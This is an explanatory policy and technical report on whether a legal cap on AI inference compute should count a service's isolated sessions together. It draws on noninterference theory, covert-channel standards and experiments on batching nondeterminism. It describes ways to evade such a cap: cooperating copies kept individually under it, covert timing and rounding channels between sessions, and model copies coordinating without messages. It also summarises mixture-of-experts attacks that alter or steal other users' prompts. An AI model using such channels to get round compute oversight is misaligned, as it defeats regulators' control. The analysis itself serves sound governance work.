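# Session isolation as a condition for exempting mass AI services from compute aggregation

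## Why a cap on running AI must say which sessions count together

An inference cap is a legal limit on how fast an AI system may compute during inference, when a trained model is used to produce outputs. The cap would be set in floating-point operations per second (FLOP/s), where one operation is a single addition or multiplication. Its supporters want to keep AI short of superintelligence, meaning ability far beyond that of any person or group of people, and they think governments can measure computing speed.

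A cap on running AI needs to define "one AI system". A session is one conversation, or one chain of requests from a customer's program, with its own inputs and outputs. A popular chatbot runs a great many sessions at once, on the same model and often in the same data centers. If a regulator adds up their computing, which is called aggregation, the service may exceed a cap that no single session comes near. One solution is an isolation exemption, which would count sessions separately if the provider showed that they share no state or memory and do not communicate with each other.

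### How one model serves many users

A language model consists mostly of weights, a very large set of numbers fixed during training. When a message arrives, the provider's software cuts the text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and runs the model in two stages, prefill and decoding. During prefill, the chips process the whole prompt at once. During decoding, the model generates the reply one token at a time, and each new token depends on all the text before it.

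The chips store intermediate results from earlier text so they don't have to recompute them for every new token. This store is called the KV cache, after the "keys" and "values" it holds. Each session has its own cache, which grows with the conversation. Providers can reuse parts of a cache when a later request begins with the same text.

Decoding for one user at a time leaves most of a chip's computing power idle. A model with 70 billion weights stored at one byte each takes up 70 gigabytes. An Nvidia H100, a common AI chip, reads about 3.35 terabytes per second from its memory, so a single pass over the weights takes around 21 milliseconds and yields one token. A lone user therefore gets about 48 tokens per second. At roughly two operations per weight per token, this uses 7 × 10^12 FLOP/s, less than 1% of what the chip can do. Every large service therefore uses batching, in which the chip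 reads the weights once and applies them to dozens of users' requests in the same pass. Without batching, each user would cost many times more to serve.

Two sessions can run on the same chip without sharing information. A plain request through an API (the interface that lets a customer's program call the model) is stateless, meaning that the program resends the whole conversation each time and the server doesn't need to keep any of it after replying. Some APIs will store a conversation on the server if the customer asks. Chat products often save past conversations, and some have a memory feature that carries facts from one conversation into the next. This feature is designed to link conversations by the same person, but it keeps different people's conversations separate.

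Even two stateless requests from strangers may use the same weights and chip and be processed in the same batch. Whether that makes them part of one system depends on how the law defines a system.

### Aguirre's proposal

*Keep the Future Human* (2025), an essay by Anthony Aguirre, proposes a specific version of the cap. Aguirre is a physicist at the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with the risks of powerful technologies. He wants to prevent a runaway in which AI systems build better AI systems faster than people can follow, and argues that the limits should be hard and as unambiguous as possible. The chapter *How to not build AGI* would cap the total compute going into any model output, including training, at 10^27 FLOP, and the rate of computing behind a model's outputs at 10^20 FLOP/s. Both figures are starting points that governments could adjust. Lower thresholds of 10^25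 FLOP and 10^18 FLOP/s would trigger reporting to a regulator, at first through quarterly good-faith estimates and later through cryptographically attested figures attached to each output.

A footnote in the same chapter equates 10^18 FLOP/s with about 1,000 H100s or about 100 of Nvidia's newer B200 chips. The cap is a hundred times higher, so it corresponds to about 100,000 H100s or, by the footnote's figure, 10,000 B200s. The B200 figure only works for low-precision arithmetic. In the 16-bit operations that Aguirre proposes as the standard unit, a B200 is a little over twice as fast as an H100, so reaching 10^18 FLOP/s takes closer to 450 of them.

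How much thinking 10^20 FLOP/s allows depends on what the figure measures. Aguirre puts the rate needed to match human text processing at 10^15 to 10^16 FLOP/s, and notes that efficiency gains have brought it as low as 3 × 10^14 for a model the size of Llama 405B, an open model from Meta with 405 billion weights. At two operations per weight for each token, the same model writing seven tokens a second needs only about 6 × 10^12. A fiftyfold gap like this can arise between the operations a model performs and the capacity of the chips it occupies, so a cap would have to specify which of the two it limits.

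Models that reason at length need far more compute. Aguirre estimates that o3, a reasoning model from OpenAI, spent 10^21 to 10^22 FLOP on each question of the ARC-AGI puzzle test, which competent people answer in 10 to 100 seconds. Matching human speed on those puzzles would have taken around 10^20 FLOP/s, which equals the cap. A single session can therefore be a very large computation, even when the average over millions of light users is small.

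### What the definitions count

The essay's Appendix A bases its accounting on the compute causal graph. For a given output, the graph contains every digital computation whose result, if changed, could have changed that output. This includes the inference itself, the preparation of the input and the data, and the training of the model. If another AI model produced one of those inputs, the graph also includes that model's computations, but it stops where a human has significantly changed the input.

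Output compute is the total compute in this graph. The inference compute rate is the growth in output compute from one output to the next, divided by the time between them:

rate = (output compute of the next output − output compute of the last one) ÷ time between them

All the sessions of a service use a model from the same training run, so the same training computations appear in all their graphs. This does not make the sessions one system when calculating the rate, because training compute is in both terms of the subtraction and cancels, leaving only the new work. If nothing in session A can affect session B, then A's new work is outside B's graph and does not count toward B's rate.

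Aguirre also asks for the definition to be applied conservatively, so that an earlier computation with a possible physical path to an output counts unless there is a "clear reason to believe" that the output is independent of it. Two requests in one batch pass through the same chip at the same time, so a possible path exists, and the burden of proof would be on the provider to give a reason for ignoring it.

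*Keep the Future Human* does not say that isolated sessions are exempt from aggregation. The exemption is an inference from the essay's causal-graph definition. The chapter on caps supports it by applying the limit to an AI system "of connected neural networks and other software", which suggests that connection determines what counts together. Other parts of the essay point the other way. For a single neural network doing inference at a steady rate, Appendix A approximates the inference compute rate as roughly the total speed of the cluster running it, which for a chatbot includes the computation for every user. The risk table in the appendixes prohibits deployment of any *model* above the cap, and a model running in ten thousand separate copies is still one model.

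Even the definition of the rate can be read both ways, since it refers to "a series of outputs" without saying whose.

### The same service, counted two ways

In an invented example, a service computes at 5 × 10^20 FLOP/s, equivalent to 500,000 H100s running at full speed by the footnote's conversion, and has 2 million sessions open. If all the sessions count together, the service runs at five times the cap. If each session counts separately and they share the compute evenly, each uses 2.5 × 10^14 FLOP/s, which is 1/400,000 of the cap.

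Both answers follow from the formula. Suppose each session produces one reply every 10 seconds, and each reply takes 2.5 × 10^15 FLOP. If the series of outputs is one session's replies, the rate is 2.5 × 10^15 FLOP divided by 10 seconds, or 2.5 × 10^14 FLOP per second. If the series is everything the service sends out, a reply leaves every 5 microseconds, so the rate is 5 × 10^20 FLOP per second.

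There are also units between the session and the service, such as a single copy of the model. One copy of a large model might occupy 100 chips, in which case this service would run 5,000 copies with 400 sessions on each.

| What counts as one system | Rate (FLOP/s) | Compared with the cap of 10^20 |
|---|---|---|
| The whole service | 5 × 10^20 | 5 times over |
| One of ten separate clusters | 5 × 10^19 | Half the cap |
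| One copy of the model on 100 chips | 10^17 | 1,000 times under |
| One average session | 2.5 × 10^14 | 400,000 times under |

Whether sessions count together affects a service's liability as well as its legality. Aguirre would hold the makers of highly capable, general and autonomous AI strictly liable for harm, without proof of fault, but with a safe harbor for systems at or below a tenth of the caps. The service's combined sessions use fifty times the safe harbor limit, while an average session uses 1/40,000 of it.

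The case for summing compute across all sessions is that it is simpler. Aguirre sees an advantage in compute limits because oversight could rely on hardware telemetry, without access to data or models. That telemetry measures a cluster's total speed, but not whether one customer's request could have influenced another's. To exempt isolated sessions, a regulator would therefore need evidence about the provider's software, and a provider that wanted more capacity would have a reason to overstate how separate its sessions are.

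The case for counting unrelated sessions separately is that the cap is meant to limit large groups of highly capable AIs working together. Aguirre's minimum picture of superintelligence is a large number of AIs, each much more capable than the best human expert, running at a hundred times human speed with excellent coordination. The essay's table of feedback loops in AI development includes a stage at which groups of AI systems improve how they work together, and it lists inference rate as the limiting factor there. Two million strangers asking for recipes and spreadsheet help do not fit that picture, although they may use as much computing as a coordinated project that does. If the cap treated both the same way, it would either restrict ordinary services or have to be set too high to restrict the dangerous project.

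Counting every session separately, with no conditions, would be worse. Someone could run a million cooperating copies and keep each one under the cap. In the example, 400,000 average sessions acting as one system would reach 10^20 FLOP/s, and 4,000 would be enough to reach the reporting threshold. An exemption is defensible only if it stops applying to groups like these, which depends mostly on how isolation is defined. Computer security has a formal version of isolation, called noninterference.

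A provider could also try to avoid the question by dividing its hardware. Aguirre describes a control in which hardware enforces a list of the other chips each chip may connect to, which would limit the size of a cluster. The service in the example could split into ten clusters of 50,000 chips, each at half the cap. Such a split is easier to check than software isolation and may be the better option for some providers, but a customer with sessions in all ten clusters could still combine the results.

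### What the law says now

The thresholds now in law mostly concern training. *Beyond Training* (Ansari, 2026) compares three regimes: the EU AI Act, which presumes systemic risk in general-purpose models trained with more than 10^25 FLOP; the US executive order that required reports above 10^26 FLOP until it was revoked; and the UK's emerging code of practice. The paper marks all three "silent" on inference.

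American statutes and bills follow the same pattern. California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, as reproduced by Counsel Stack, defines a frontier model as one trained with more than 10^26 operations. S. 2938, a 2025 Senate bill, uses the same number to define an "advanced artificial intelligence system", according to Congress Docket's summary, but would let the Secretary of Energy set a different definition by rule if Congress approves it. The defined terms in the *Great American Artificial Intelligence Act*, a discussion draft, include "frontier model" and "large frontier developer", according to the section-by-section summary from Rep. Trahan's office, so its units are also models and the companies that make them.

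An earlier bill, which lapsed when the 118th Congress ended in January 2025, came closer to a limit on speed. Its text on GovInfo, the US government's publications site, defines a "covered data center" by the theoretical maximum capacity of machines in one place, and sets the threshold at 10^20 operations, the number Aguirre uses. But this definition measures equipment, so it covers a data center with that capacity whether it is busy or half idle, and whether it serves one user or a million.

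The most restrictive of the recent US bills defines what it bans without relying on compute. Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar unveiled it in September 2026, as ABC News reported in *Sen. Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence, create Dept. of AI* (2026). Their summary, *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, defines superintelligence by capability, as a system that matches or exceeds human cognitive performance across a broad range of tasks, could easily be modified to do so, or could plan and carry out the disempowerment of humanity. The bill also bans systems with any of six "precursor" traits. Reason's *Bernie Sanders' 'superintelligence' ban would criminalize today's AI* (2026) quotes the first as the capacity to automate or greatly accelerate AI research.

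A capability test means the regulator does not have to add up compute, but it does not settle what counts as one system. A thousand copies of a model, organized as a team, may be able to do research that one copy cannot. If the team counts as one system, it could be unlawful even though each copy is lawful on its own. The words "easily be modified" might already cover this, since connecting copies is fairly easy, but a court could also read them as referring only to changes in the model itself.

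Limiting training instead would avoid most of the difficulty. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, by Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, proposes a coalition led by the United States and China that would ban training runs above 10^24 FLOP, require approval and monitoring for those between 10^22 and 10^24, and restrict research that advances toward superintelligence. People could keep using current AI. Groups of chips larger than the equivalent of 16 H100s would have to be in monitored facilities, where inspectors would check whether they were running existing models or training new ones. That is easier to check than whether two sessions are independent, and it requires no rule for adding sessions together.

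The weakness of relying on training limits is that a developer can get more out of a model by using more compute to run it. According to Ansari, a capability that takes 10^26 FLOP of training when the model answers in a single pass may take only 10^24 if the system samples many answers or reasons for longer, which is the most that Scher and colleagues would allow for any training run.

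## Theory: what it takes for two sessions to be independent

An isolation exemption needs a definition of isolation precise enough to test. Computer scientists began working on one in the early 1970s, when different customers' programs already shared machines, much as sessions now share chips.

### The confinement problem

Lampson (1973), in *A Note on the Confinement Problem*, considered a customer who runs someone else's program on private data. The operating system can stop the program from opening files it has no right to open, but it is harder to stop the program from passing the customer's data to the program's owner while it does its job. Lampson called this the confinement problem and wanted a solution that would work for any program, including one written to leak.

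Lampson listed seven possible leaks. Four are simple: the program can store the data until its owner next calls it, write the data to a permanent file, put it in a temporary file that the owner reads before it is deleted, or send a message. The other three are subtler. The program can encode data in its bill, which the owner has to see. It can open and close a file that the owner's program also tries to open, so that whether each attempt succeeds conveys one bit. It can also vary how heavily it loads the machine, which speeds up or slows down whatever else is running. This last channel is noisy, but Lampson pointed out that with the right encoding the data will get through reliably as long as the effect is not zero.

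A program that keeps no memory between calls and calls no other program cannot leak information. Lampson called this rule total isolation and thought it was impractical, because even routine requests to the operating system can carry information. He proposed instead that every program a confined program calls must be either confined or trusted. The operating system has to be trusted, so its designers must find and block every channel that could leak information. He doubted that any rigorous method would find them all in even a moderately complex system. If blocking a channel took too many resources, he suggested limiting how much information it could carry.

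In an AI service, the sessions correspond to the confined programs, and the serving software, which schedules requests, forms batches and manages caches, corresponds to the operating system. A plain API request is memoryless in Lampson's sense, but it still passes through software that handles everyone else's requests, so an exemption would depend on how far a regulator can trust that software. Lampson's worst case, a program built to leak, is also the right one to assume for a cap, because anyone trying to evade the cap would control both sessions and want them to communicate.

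### Noninterference

Goguen and Meseguer's *Security Policies and Security Models* (1982) replaced the list of leaks with a single condition. One group of users does not interfere with another if nothing the first group does affects what the second group sees.

Their model of a computer is a machine that is always in some state. Each command from a user moves it to a new state, and in each state every user sees some output. Let w be a complete history of commands, each labeled with the user who gave it, and let out(w, u) be what user u sees after that history. Let P_G(w) be the same history with every command from group G deleted. Then G does not interfere with group H if

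out(w, u) = out(P_G(w), u) for every history w and every user u in H.

*Noninterference, Transitivity, and Channel-Control Security Policies* (Rushby, 1992) describes the test for interference as an experiment. A user in group H gives one more command and tries to work out from the result whether group G's commands were in the history. If any such experiment succeeds, G has interfered with H. Goguen and Meseguer call a group isolated if it and the users outside it do not interfere with each other, so a test of two sessions has to run in both directions.

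The words "every history" make the condition strict. If A can create a file that B is able to open, then A interferes with B even if B never actually opens it, because B opens it in some possible history. A log cannot prove isolation, because it records one history and the condition requires comparing that history with one that did not happen.

Engineers can prove noninterference without checking infinitely many histories. Rushby's version of a theorem by Goguen and Meseguer reduces the proof to three conditions on single steps. Engineers first group the states that look the same to B. They then show that B gets the same output in any two states that look the same, that such states still look the same after the same command, and that a command from A never changes how the state looks to B. Noninterference follows for histories of any length. The proof covers a description of the system, so,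 as Goguen and Meseguer stressed, someone also has to verify that the code matches the description.

McLean (1990) noted in *Security Models and Information Flow* that the original condition assumes a deterministic machine. Language models usually choose each token at random, so B's reply can differ between two runs even if A does nothing. The natural fix is to compare the probabilities of everything B might see. Sun and Xiao (2026) do this for AI services in *Where the Savings Go*. They compare two worlds. In one, a customer sends a text that others may also have sent, and in the other, the customer sends random text of the same length. Other customers' observations include the content of replies, the arrival time of each token, billing and rejected requests. The statistical distance between these observations in the two worlds must stay within a set allowance. If the allowance is zero,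 nobody can tell the two worlds apart better than by guessing.

Their definition suits privacy between strangers but would be too weak for a cap, because it compares two worlds in which the texts have the same length and the requests otherwise match. Two cooperating sessions could pass this test and still signal through the amount of work they request, as in Lampson's example of varying the load. A regulator would need the stricter comparison, in which everything A does can change.

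### Aguirre's test has the same form

In *Keep the Future Human*, a computation belongs to an output's compute causal graph if changing the computation's result could change the output. To test noninterference between sessions A and B, one deletes A's commands and checks whether B could see a difference. Both tests compare what happened with what would have happened otherwise, and under either one, A and B are connected if even one possible change in A reaches B.

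Aguirre's graph includes information that users may get outside the system, which Goguen and Meseguer acknowledge but leave out of their model. If a customer's program copies A's answer into B's prompt, A's computation becomes part of B's graph, even if the service itself satisfies noninterference.

The graph stops where a human has significantly changed the input. Noninterference can accommodate such an exception. In Rushby's version of noninterference, one party may affect another only if an approved intermediary acts in between. His main example is an encryption device in which information may pass from the private side to the network only through the encryption unit or a bypass for message headers. Under the cap, the human would be the intermediary, although mathematics cannot determine which changes are significant.

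The graph also includes all the work behind an influence, however short the message. Suppose A spends 10^19 FLOP on a calculation and B learns only whether the answer was yes or no. Any step that could have changed the answer belongs in B's graph, so that one bit can add most of the 10^19 FLOP to it.

Aguirre's conservative default requires the provider to give a clear reason for treating sessions as independent, whereas in ordinary security testing a product passes if experts look for leaks and find none. A search that finds no leaks is a weak reason, given Lampson's doubts about finding every channel. A proof of the kind Rushby describes would be much stronger, and so would running the sessions on unconnected machines. It makes sense to put this burden on the provider, who has the code and can change it. But physical paths exist between almost all the sessions in a data center, so the default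 would cancel the exemption unless the law specified what evidence is good enough.

### Changing A and watching B

In a hypothetical example, session A reviews a long contract for one customer while session B drafts a short email for another. A tester records everything B receives, then resets the service and runs it again with a different contract in A. The tester keeps B's prompt, the random numbers that select B's words, and all other requests the same.

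B's words might change, so that the email now begins "Glad to hear" instead of "Pleased to hear". A has influenced B, perhaps only because rounding in a shared batch decided between two almost equally likely words, and B's customer may learn nothing from the change. Purdue University's *Noninterference and Nondeducibility*, a set of lecture notes, gives a similar example in which a system combines a secret message with random bits before showing the result to an observer. Changing the message changes what the observer sees, which violates noninterference, but the observer cannot learn anything about the message. The notes use this to argue that noninterference may be too strong. The comparison only works for B if B's customer doesn't know what the email would otherwise have said. A cooperating customer could send a prompt whose usual answer is known and treat any departure from it as a signal.

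B's words might also stay the same but arrive 40 milliseconds later, because the new contract is longer. This counts as dependence only if the arrival time is part of the output. Sun and Xiao include it, while Aguirre's definition refers only to a change in the output. Timing is hard to exclude, because a delay can affect later text. If B's customer runs a program that measures the delay and chooses the next prompt accordingly, A has changed what B writes next.

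Finally, A might save a summary of the contract in a folder that B can read. If B never opens the folder, B's email is the same in both runs and the tester sees no difference. The tester would see a difference if B were asked to open the folder, so a good test has to vary B's requests as well as A's.

### Three ways to word the exemption

A law could exempt sessions that share no state, sessions that do not influence each other's outputs, or sessions whose influence on each other stays below a stated number of bits per second. The table applies each wording to simple cases, using 1 bit per second as the limit.

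| Case | Share no state | No influence on outputs | Below 1 bit per second |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strangers' sessions share only the model's weights | Count together | Count separately | Count separately |
| B can read files that A saved | Count together | Count together | Count together |
| A's workload changes B's speed but not its words | Count together | Depends on whether timing is an output | Depends on the measured rate |
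| Rounding in a shared batch changes a word in B's reply | Count together | Count together | Depends on the measured rate |
| A uses delays to send B a ten-bit answer over a minute | Count together | Depends on whether timing is an output | Count separately |

No two sessions would pass a literal "share no state" test, since every session uses the same weights. Drafters could count only state that one session can change and another can read. That would exclude the weights, which don't change while the service is running. However, if the provider later trains on A's conversation, something from A may reach sessions that use the new version. The narrower wording is easy to understand, and it covers the shared folder. But it also treats strangers who wait in the same queue as sharing state, because each request changes the queue, which affects everyone behind it.

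If drafters listed the kinds of state that matter, such as files, saved conversations and caches, the list would miss other ways to pass information. In Lampson's example of the file that two programs try to open, the leaking program never writes to the file. The list would also miss signals sent through shared hardware. *A Guide to Understanding Covert Channel Analysis of Trusted Systems* (Gligor, 1993), written for the US National Computer Security Center, explains that programs sharing processors, memory or the connections between them can signal through timing, no matter how designers specify the software.

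"No influence on outputs" is closest to the purpose of the cap, because influence allows sessions to act as one system. If timing counts as an output, however, almost no large service would qualify, because each customer's requests slightly delay other customers' requests and may cause the service to reject some at busy times. Excluding timing would let two cooperating sessions signal to each other through delays and remain exempt.

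Removing the timing channels could hurt performance. In 1975 Steven Lipner considered giving each user a virtual clock that depended only on that user's own activity. According to a lecture summary from Purdue University, he concluded that closing such channels would impose an "unreasonable performance penalty", and noted that users also have a sense of time outside the system. Gligor reports another method, called fuzzy time, which randomizes the relationship between a program's clock and real time. It slowed a VAX, a common computer of the period, by only 5–6%. But fuzzy time makes a channel slower and noisier without closing it, so it suits a limit on leakage better than a ban on influence.

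### Leakage limits in older standards

The US Department of Defense set limits on leakage for its own computers in the Trusted Computer System Evaluation Criteria (the "Orange Book"), published in 1983 and made a department standard in 1985. One section, *A Guideline on Covert Channels*, classes a channel above 100 bits per second as "high" because many computer terminals ran at about that speed. It treats channels with a maximum below 1 bit per second as acceptable in most settings. Wherever possible, the system should also be able to record the use of channels that may exceed one bit every ten seconds.

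These numbers were chosen more for engineering convenience than from a theory of harm. Gligor wrote that the lower limits, 0.1 and 1 bit per second, are "not justified based on any specific policy", and recommended setting limits according to what an attacker could do with the information. In a system holding 10,000 satellite images of about 2.1 million bits each, a channel of 10,000 bits per second leaks around 18 images an hour, less than 0.2% of the total, which he considered a negligible threat. In a system that uses each 64-bit encryption key for eight hours, a channel of 0.1 bits per second leaks a key in under 11 minutes. The limit there should be about 0.002 bits per second, one five-millionth of the rate he accepted for the images.

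A channel of 1 bit per second carries 86,400 bits a day, or about 11 kilobytes, enough for roughly 1,800 words of plain text. Gligor estimates the combined rate of parallel channels by adding their individual rates, but the Orange Book did not require evaluators to consider the combined rate. In the invented service described earlier, 400,000 average sessions together reach the cap. If each had its own channel of 1 bit per second, they could exchange up to 50 kilobytes every second. A limit for AI services would have to apply to the total across a group of sessions, because a limit on each pair would allow almost any amount of communication across the group.

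The value of a bit depends on how much work went into producing it. If session A tests 1,024 designs and finds the best one, it can identify that design to session B with ten bits. Sending them takes ten seconds at 1 bit per second, and B gets the benefit of the entire search. Continuous cooperation would be much harder at that rate. A model that writes 48 tokens per second from a vocabulary of 100,000 produces up to 800 bits per second before compression, so a partner receiving 1 bit per second could not follow its reasoning. A leakage limit would therefore restrict close cooperation but still let sessions share the results of large searches, which may be what someone evading the cap wants.

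A cap on channel rates could also penalize services that nobody is misusing. Gligor's method measures the highest rate a channel can reach when only the sender and receiver are using the machine, with no noise from other users. On a secured version of Unix, he found a maximum of about 48 bits per second for a channel that works by filling up a table of files in use, and about 0.5 for one that works through directories. The first exceeds a limit of 1 bit per second even if no program ever uses it. Measuring the maximum makes sense for a cap because an evader could wait until other users are inactive, but the result would apply to every ordinary session on the same system.

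Combining the wordings would work better than using any one of them. The law could forbid any route by which one customer's session can read what another has stored. This ban would cover the fast channels, which are also the easiest to describe in law. A leakage limit would then apply only to what remains, mainly timing and rounding effects that are too costly to remove. Regulators would have to derive that limit from the kinds of cooperation they want to prevent, since the Orange Book's figures were chosen for terminals and military secrets.

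### Copies that act alike without communicating

Sessions can be similar without influencing each other. Two copies of one model will often give the same answer to the same question because they share the same training. If a major earthquake occurs, thousands of sessions may discuss it within minutes, which would make them look closely connected in a log.

McLean showed why such a connection is not a leak. In his example, a system must copy each new entry to a secret audit file before writing it to a public file. The public file therefore always matches what the secret file held a moment earlier, but the secret file does not influence it, because both entries come from the same user's request. McLean concluded that a security breach requires a causal dependency as well as a statistical one. The same reasoning applies to the two copies. If a tester changes A's question, B's answer stays the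 same, so A's computing is outside B's causal graph, and their shared training cancels out of the rate.

Supporters of a cap might still want to count the copies together, because copies of one model may coordinate without exchanging messages. Suppose a thousand agents must all choose the same time to act, out of a thousand possible times, without communicating. Strangers would almost certainly fail, but copies that reason the same way might succeed. Copies may also share a flaw that makes them all do something harmful at once in response to the same news.

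Adding up the copies' computing would not prevent this, because the resemblance comes from training. It would be just as strong if the copies ran slowly, or at different companies that were each far below the cap. The resemblance also does not let the copies pool their work. A thousand copies solving one problem in the same way mostly produce the same answer a thousand times. If they work on different parts of the problem, their results have to be combined somewhere, and the channel that carries those results is an influence that the rule can cover. For the purpose of aggregation, the case for ignoring common causes is therefore stronger than the case for counting them. Shared flaws are a reason to test a model before its release, regardless of how fast it runs.

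Common causes affect how to measure leakage. The timing channels in Gligor's guide only work if the sender and receiver share a code beforehand that sets when to signal and what each delay means. Two copies of a model might arrive at the same code independently, or a customer could put it in both prompts. A tester should therefore give both sessions a code in advance and measure how much information passes between them.

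## Experiments on batching: when one user's request changes another's answer

In the example of the contract and the email, rounding in a shared batch changed a word in another user's answer. This also happens in real services. Engineers have traced the cause, and since 2025 they have developed several ways to prevent it.

### How a batch changes a sum

A language model chooses each token by scoring every token in its vocabulary. It computes each score by adding up long lists of numbers, layer after layer. A GPU, the type of chip that does this work, has many cores running in parallel. Small programs called kernels divide the additions among the cores differently depending on the batch size.

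*CORUN* (Zhao, Yang et al., 2026) gives the example of summing a list of four numbers on a chip with two cores. If the batch has only this list, the kernel splits it in half so that neither core is idle, sums each half on its own core, and adds the two results. If the batch has four lists, both cores are already busy, so each core takes whole lists and sums them from left to right.

In exact arithmetic, both methods give the same total. But chips store numbers in floating point, which keeps a fixed number of significant digits, so they round after each addition. Suppose a chip keeps three digits and adds 1,000, 4, 4 and −1,000, whose exact total is 8.

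| Batch | Steps | Total |
|---|---|---|
| This list alone, split in half | 1,000 + 4 rounds to 1,000; 4 − 1,000 = −996; 1,000 − 996 = 4 | 4 |
| Four lists, each added in order | 1,000 + 4 rounds to 1,000; 1,000 + 4 rounds to 1,000; 1,000 − 1,000 = 0 | 0 |

If this total were one word's score and a second word scored 2, the model would choose the first word when the request ran alone and the second when it ran with three other requests.

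Real chips usually store running totals to about seven digits, so the differences are much smaller than in this example, but they are common. *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (2025), a blog post from the AI company Thinking Machines Lab, reports that adding the same eight numbers in 10,000 random orders gave 102 different totals.

The company also ruled out the popular explanation that replies vary because the cores finish in an unpredictable order. It multiplied the same two matrices 1,000 times on a GPU and got identical results every time. A server that received the same set of requests again would send the same replies. A customer who repeats a request can get a different reply because the other customers' requests have changed.

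### How often the words change

Thinking Machines Lab gave Qwen3-235B, a large open model, the prompt "Tell me about Richard Feynman" 1,000 times, with the random choice of tokens switched off. It got 80 different answers. All 1,000 responses were identical for the first 102 tokens. At the 103rd, where the text gave Feynman's birthplace, 992 continued with "Queens, New York" and 8 with "New York City".

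Gond, Kamath and colleagues (2026), in *LLM-42*, tested what happens after such a split by running 350 requests on Llama-3.1-8B, a small open model, first one at a time and then in changing batches. The first few hundred tokens typically matched. After the first mismatch, the two versions rarely agreed for long, because each new token depends on the ones before it, so one changed token can alter the rest of the reply.

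*Understanding and Mitigating Numerical Sources of Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* reports that the effect is especially strong in reasoning models, where early rounding differences can grow into different chains of thought and affect accuracy as well as wording.

### What one request can change in another

In most models, the content of A's request has no direct effect on B's reply, though the number of requests in the batch might affect it. Gond and colleagues explain that the calculation for each token uses only that token's own inputs, and that other requests matter only through how the kernels group the additions.

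The length of one request can also affect how another is computed. SGLang, an open-source program for serving models, can process prompts in chunks of up to 8,192 tokens. In an example from LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* (2025), users A and B each send a prompt of 6,000 tokens. The first chunk holds all of A's prompt and 2,192 tokens of B's. If A's prompt were longer, SGLang would cut B's prompt earlier and might group the sums for that prompt differently. In *Vosti*, Qin, Du and colleagues (2026) found that a widely used kernel in both SGLang and vLLM, a similar program, adjusts its method according to a length limit for the whole batch, so one long conversation can affect the rounding in all the others in the batch.

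### Mixture-of-experts models

Many of the largest models are mixtures of experts. Each layer contains many small networks called experts, and a router sends each token to a few of them. Qwen3-30B, for example, uses 8 of 128 experts per token. Depending on how the router works, the content of one request can affect the answer to another.

Early mixture-of-experts models often limited how many tokens each expert could take from a batch. Hayes, Shumailov and Yona (2024), in *Buffer Overflow in Mixture of Experts*, showed that an attacker could exploit this limit. They used Mixtral, an open model that has no such limit by default, and added a limit of 38 tokens per expert. The victim's prompt asked for 1 + 1, and the attacker controlled the other seven prompts in the batch. By trying random changes to those prompts, the attacker filled an expert that the victim's prompt needed, which changed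 the model's most likely answer from "2" to "1". The attack depended on putting the victim's prompt last in the batch, and it failed once each expert could take half of the batch's tokens.

That attack changed an answer without revealing anything about the victim's prompt. *Stealing User Prompts from Mixture of Experts* (2024) describes one that does reveal it, in a design where each expert selects its own tokens from the whole batch. One user's tokens can displace another's, and the effect on the output gives an attacker a side channel for recovering the other user's text.

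Newer models mostly avoid these designs. *Opportunistic Expert Activation* (Oncescu, Wu and colleagues, 2025) reports that leading open models such as Kimi K2, DeepSeek-V3 and Qwen3 select the highest-scoring experts for each token separately. If there is also no limit on how many tokens each expert can process, other requests in the batch can affect the choice only through rounding, when two experts have nearly equal scores.

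However, researchers are now making answers depend on other users' requests again to save time. The chip has to read each expert in use from memory, and a batch of 16 tokens on Qwen3-30B needs about 82 of the 128 experts on average. *XShare* (2026) reports that batches of 32 and 64 tokens used 62% and 95% of all experts. Oncescu and colleagues give each token only its top few experts, then let it use others already loaded for other tokens in the batch. With batches of 16, this reduced the time spent in the expert layers by 39% on Qwen3-30B and 15% on the larger Qwen3-235B, with no significant loss of accuracy.

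The same experiments show how much a token can depend on its neighbors. When each token in Qwen3-30B could use only its top three experts, the model scored 51.2% on competition mathematics problems. Letting tokens also use their neighbors' experts raised the score to 80.0%, close to the normal 80.4%. *BASE* (2026) goes further by fixing the number of experts that a batch may load and choosing them for the batch as a whole. *Capacity-Aware Inference* (2025) would bring back limits on each expert, so that overloaded experts don't delay the others.

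These are research methods, but providers have good reason to adopt them. *Opportunistic Expert Activation* came from a team at Together AI, which serves open models to customers. A regulator could reasonably ask a provider seeking an exemption not to use these methods, because they allow one customer's text to influence another's reply. The provider would lose some speed but could still use ordinary batching.

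### Why a literal causal test fails

Ordinary batching is enough to put A's computation in B's causal graph, as Aguirre defines it. The model's output determines when A's reply ends. If that reply ended one token sooner, A's request would leave the batch earlier, the kernels might divide B's sums differently, and a word in B's reply could change.

In the hypothetical service described earlier, each copy of the model handles 400 sessions. Requests constantly join and leave the batch, so session A can affect session B, and B can later affect session C. Under a literal test, all 400 would soon count as one system with a combined rate of 10^17 FLOP/s, which is still only a thousandth of the cap. But if the service sends each new request to the least busy copy, the length of A's reply also affects which copy a later customer gets. The test would then link sessions across the whole service, which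 runs at five times the cap.

A law that used the causal definition without qualification would prohibit the service because of rounding differences. That is the wrong result for a rule about cooperating AI systems, because a customer who reads "New York City" instead of "Queens, New York" learns nothing about what other users wrote and cannot build on their work.

Two sessions controlled by one customer could try to use rounding as a covert channel. One would change the batch size by sending more or fewer requests, and the other would watch for changes in its replies. If the sender could choose which of the 80 Feynman answers the other session received, each answer would carry about 6.3 bits. At 48 tokens per second, a 1,000-token answer takes 21 seconds, so the rate would be about 0.3 bits per second. The real rate would be lower, because requests from hundreds of other users also affect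 the batch size. A prompt with more near-ties could carry more, and so could an API that reports the probability of each token, which would reveal numerical changes too small to alter the words. A regulator would have to measure these cases before treating the channel as negligible.

### Adding in a fixed order

The most direct remedy is to make the kernels batch-invariant, so that they add each request's numbers in the same order whatever else is in the batch. For matrix multiplication, Thinking Machines Lab used a single kernel configuration for every batch size, which was about 20% slower than Nvidia's standard library. For attention, the step in which the model uses earlier text, standard software splits the text into equal parts, and the number of parts depends on how busy the chip is. The company fixed the size of the parts instead, so a text of 1,000 tokens always becomes three parts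 of 256 tokens and one of 232.

With these changes, all 1,000 Feynman answers were identical. In a separate speed test with a smaller model, the changes increased the time to generate 1,000 short replies from 26 seconds to 42.

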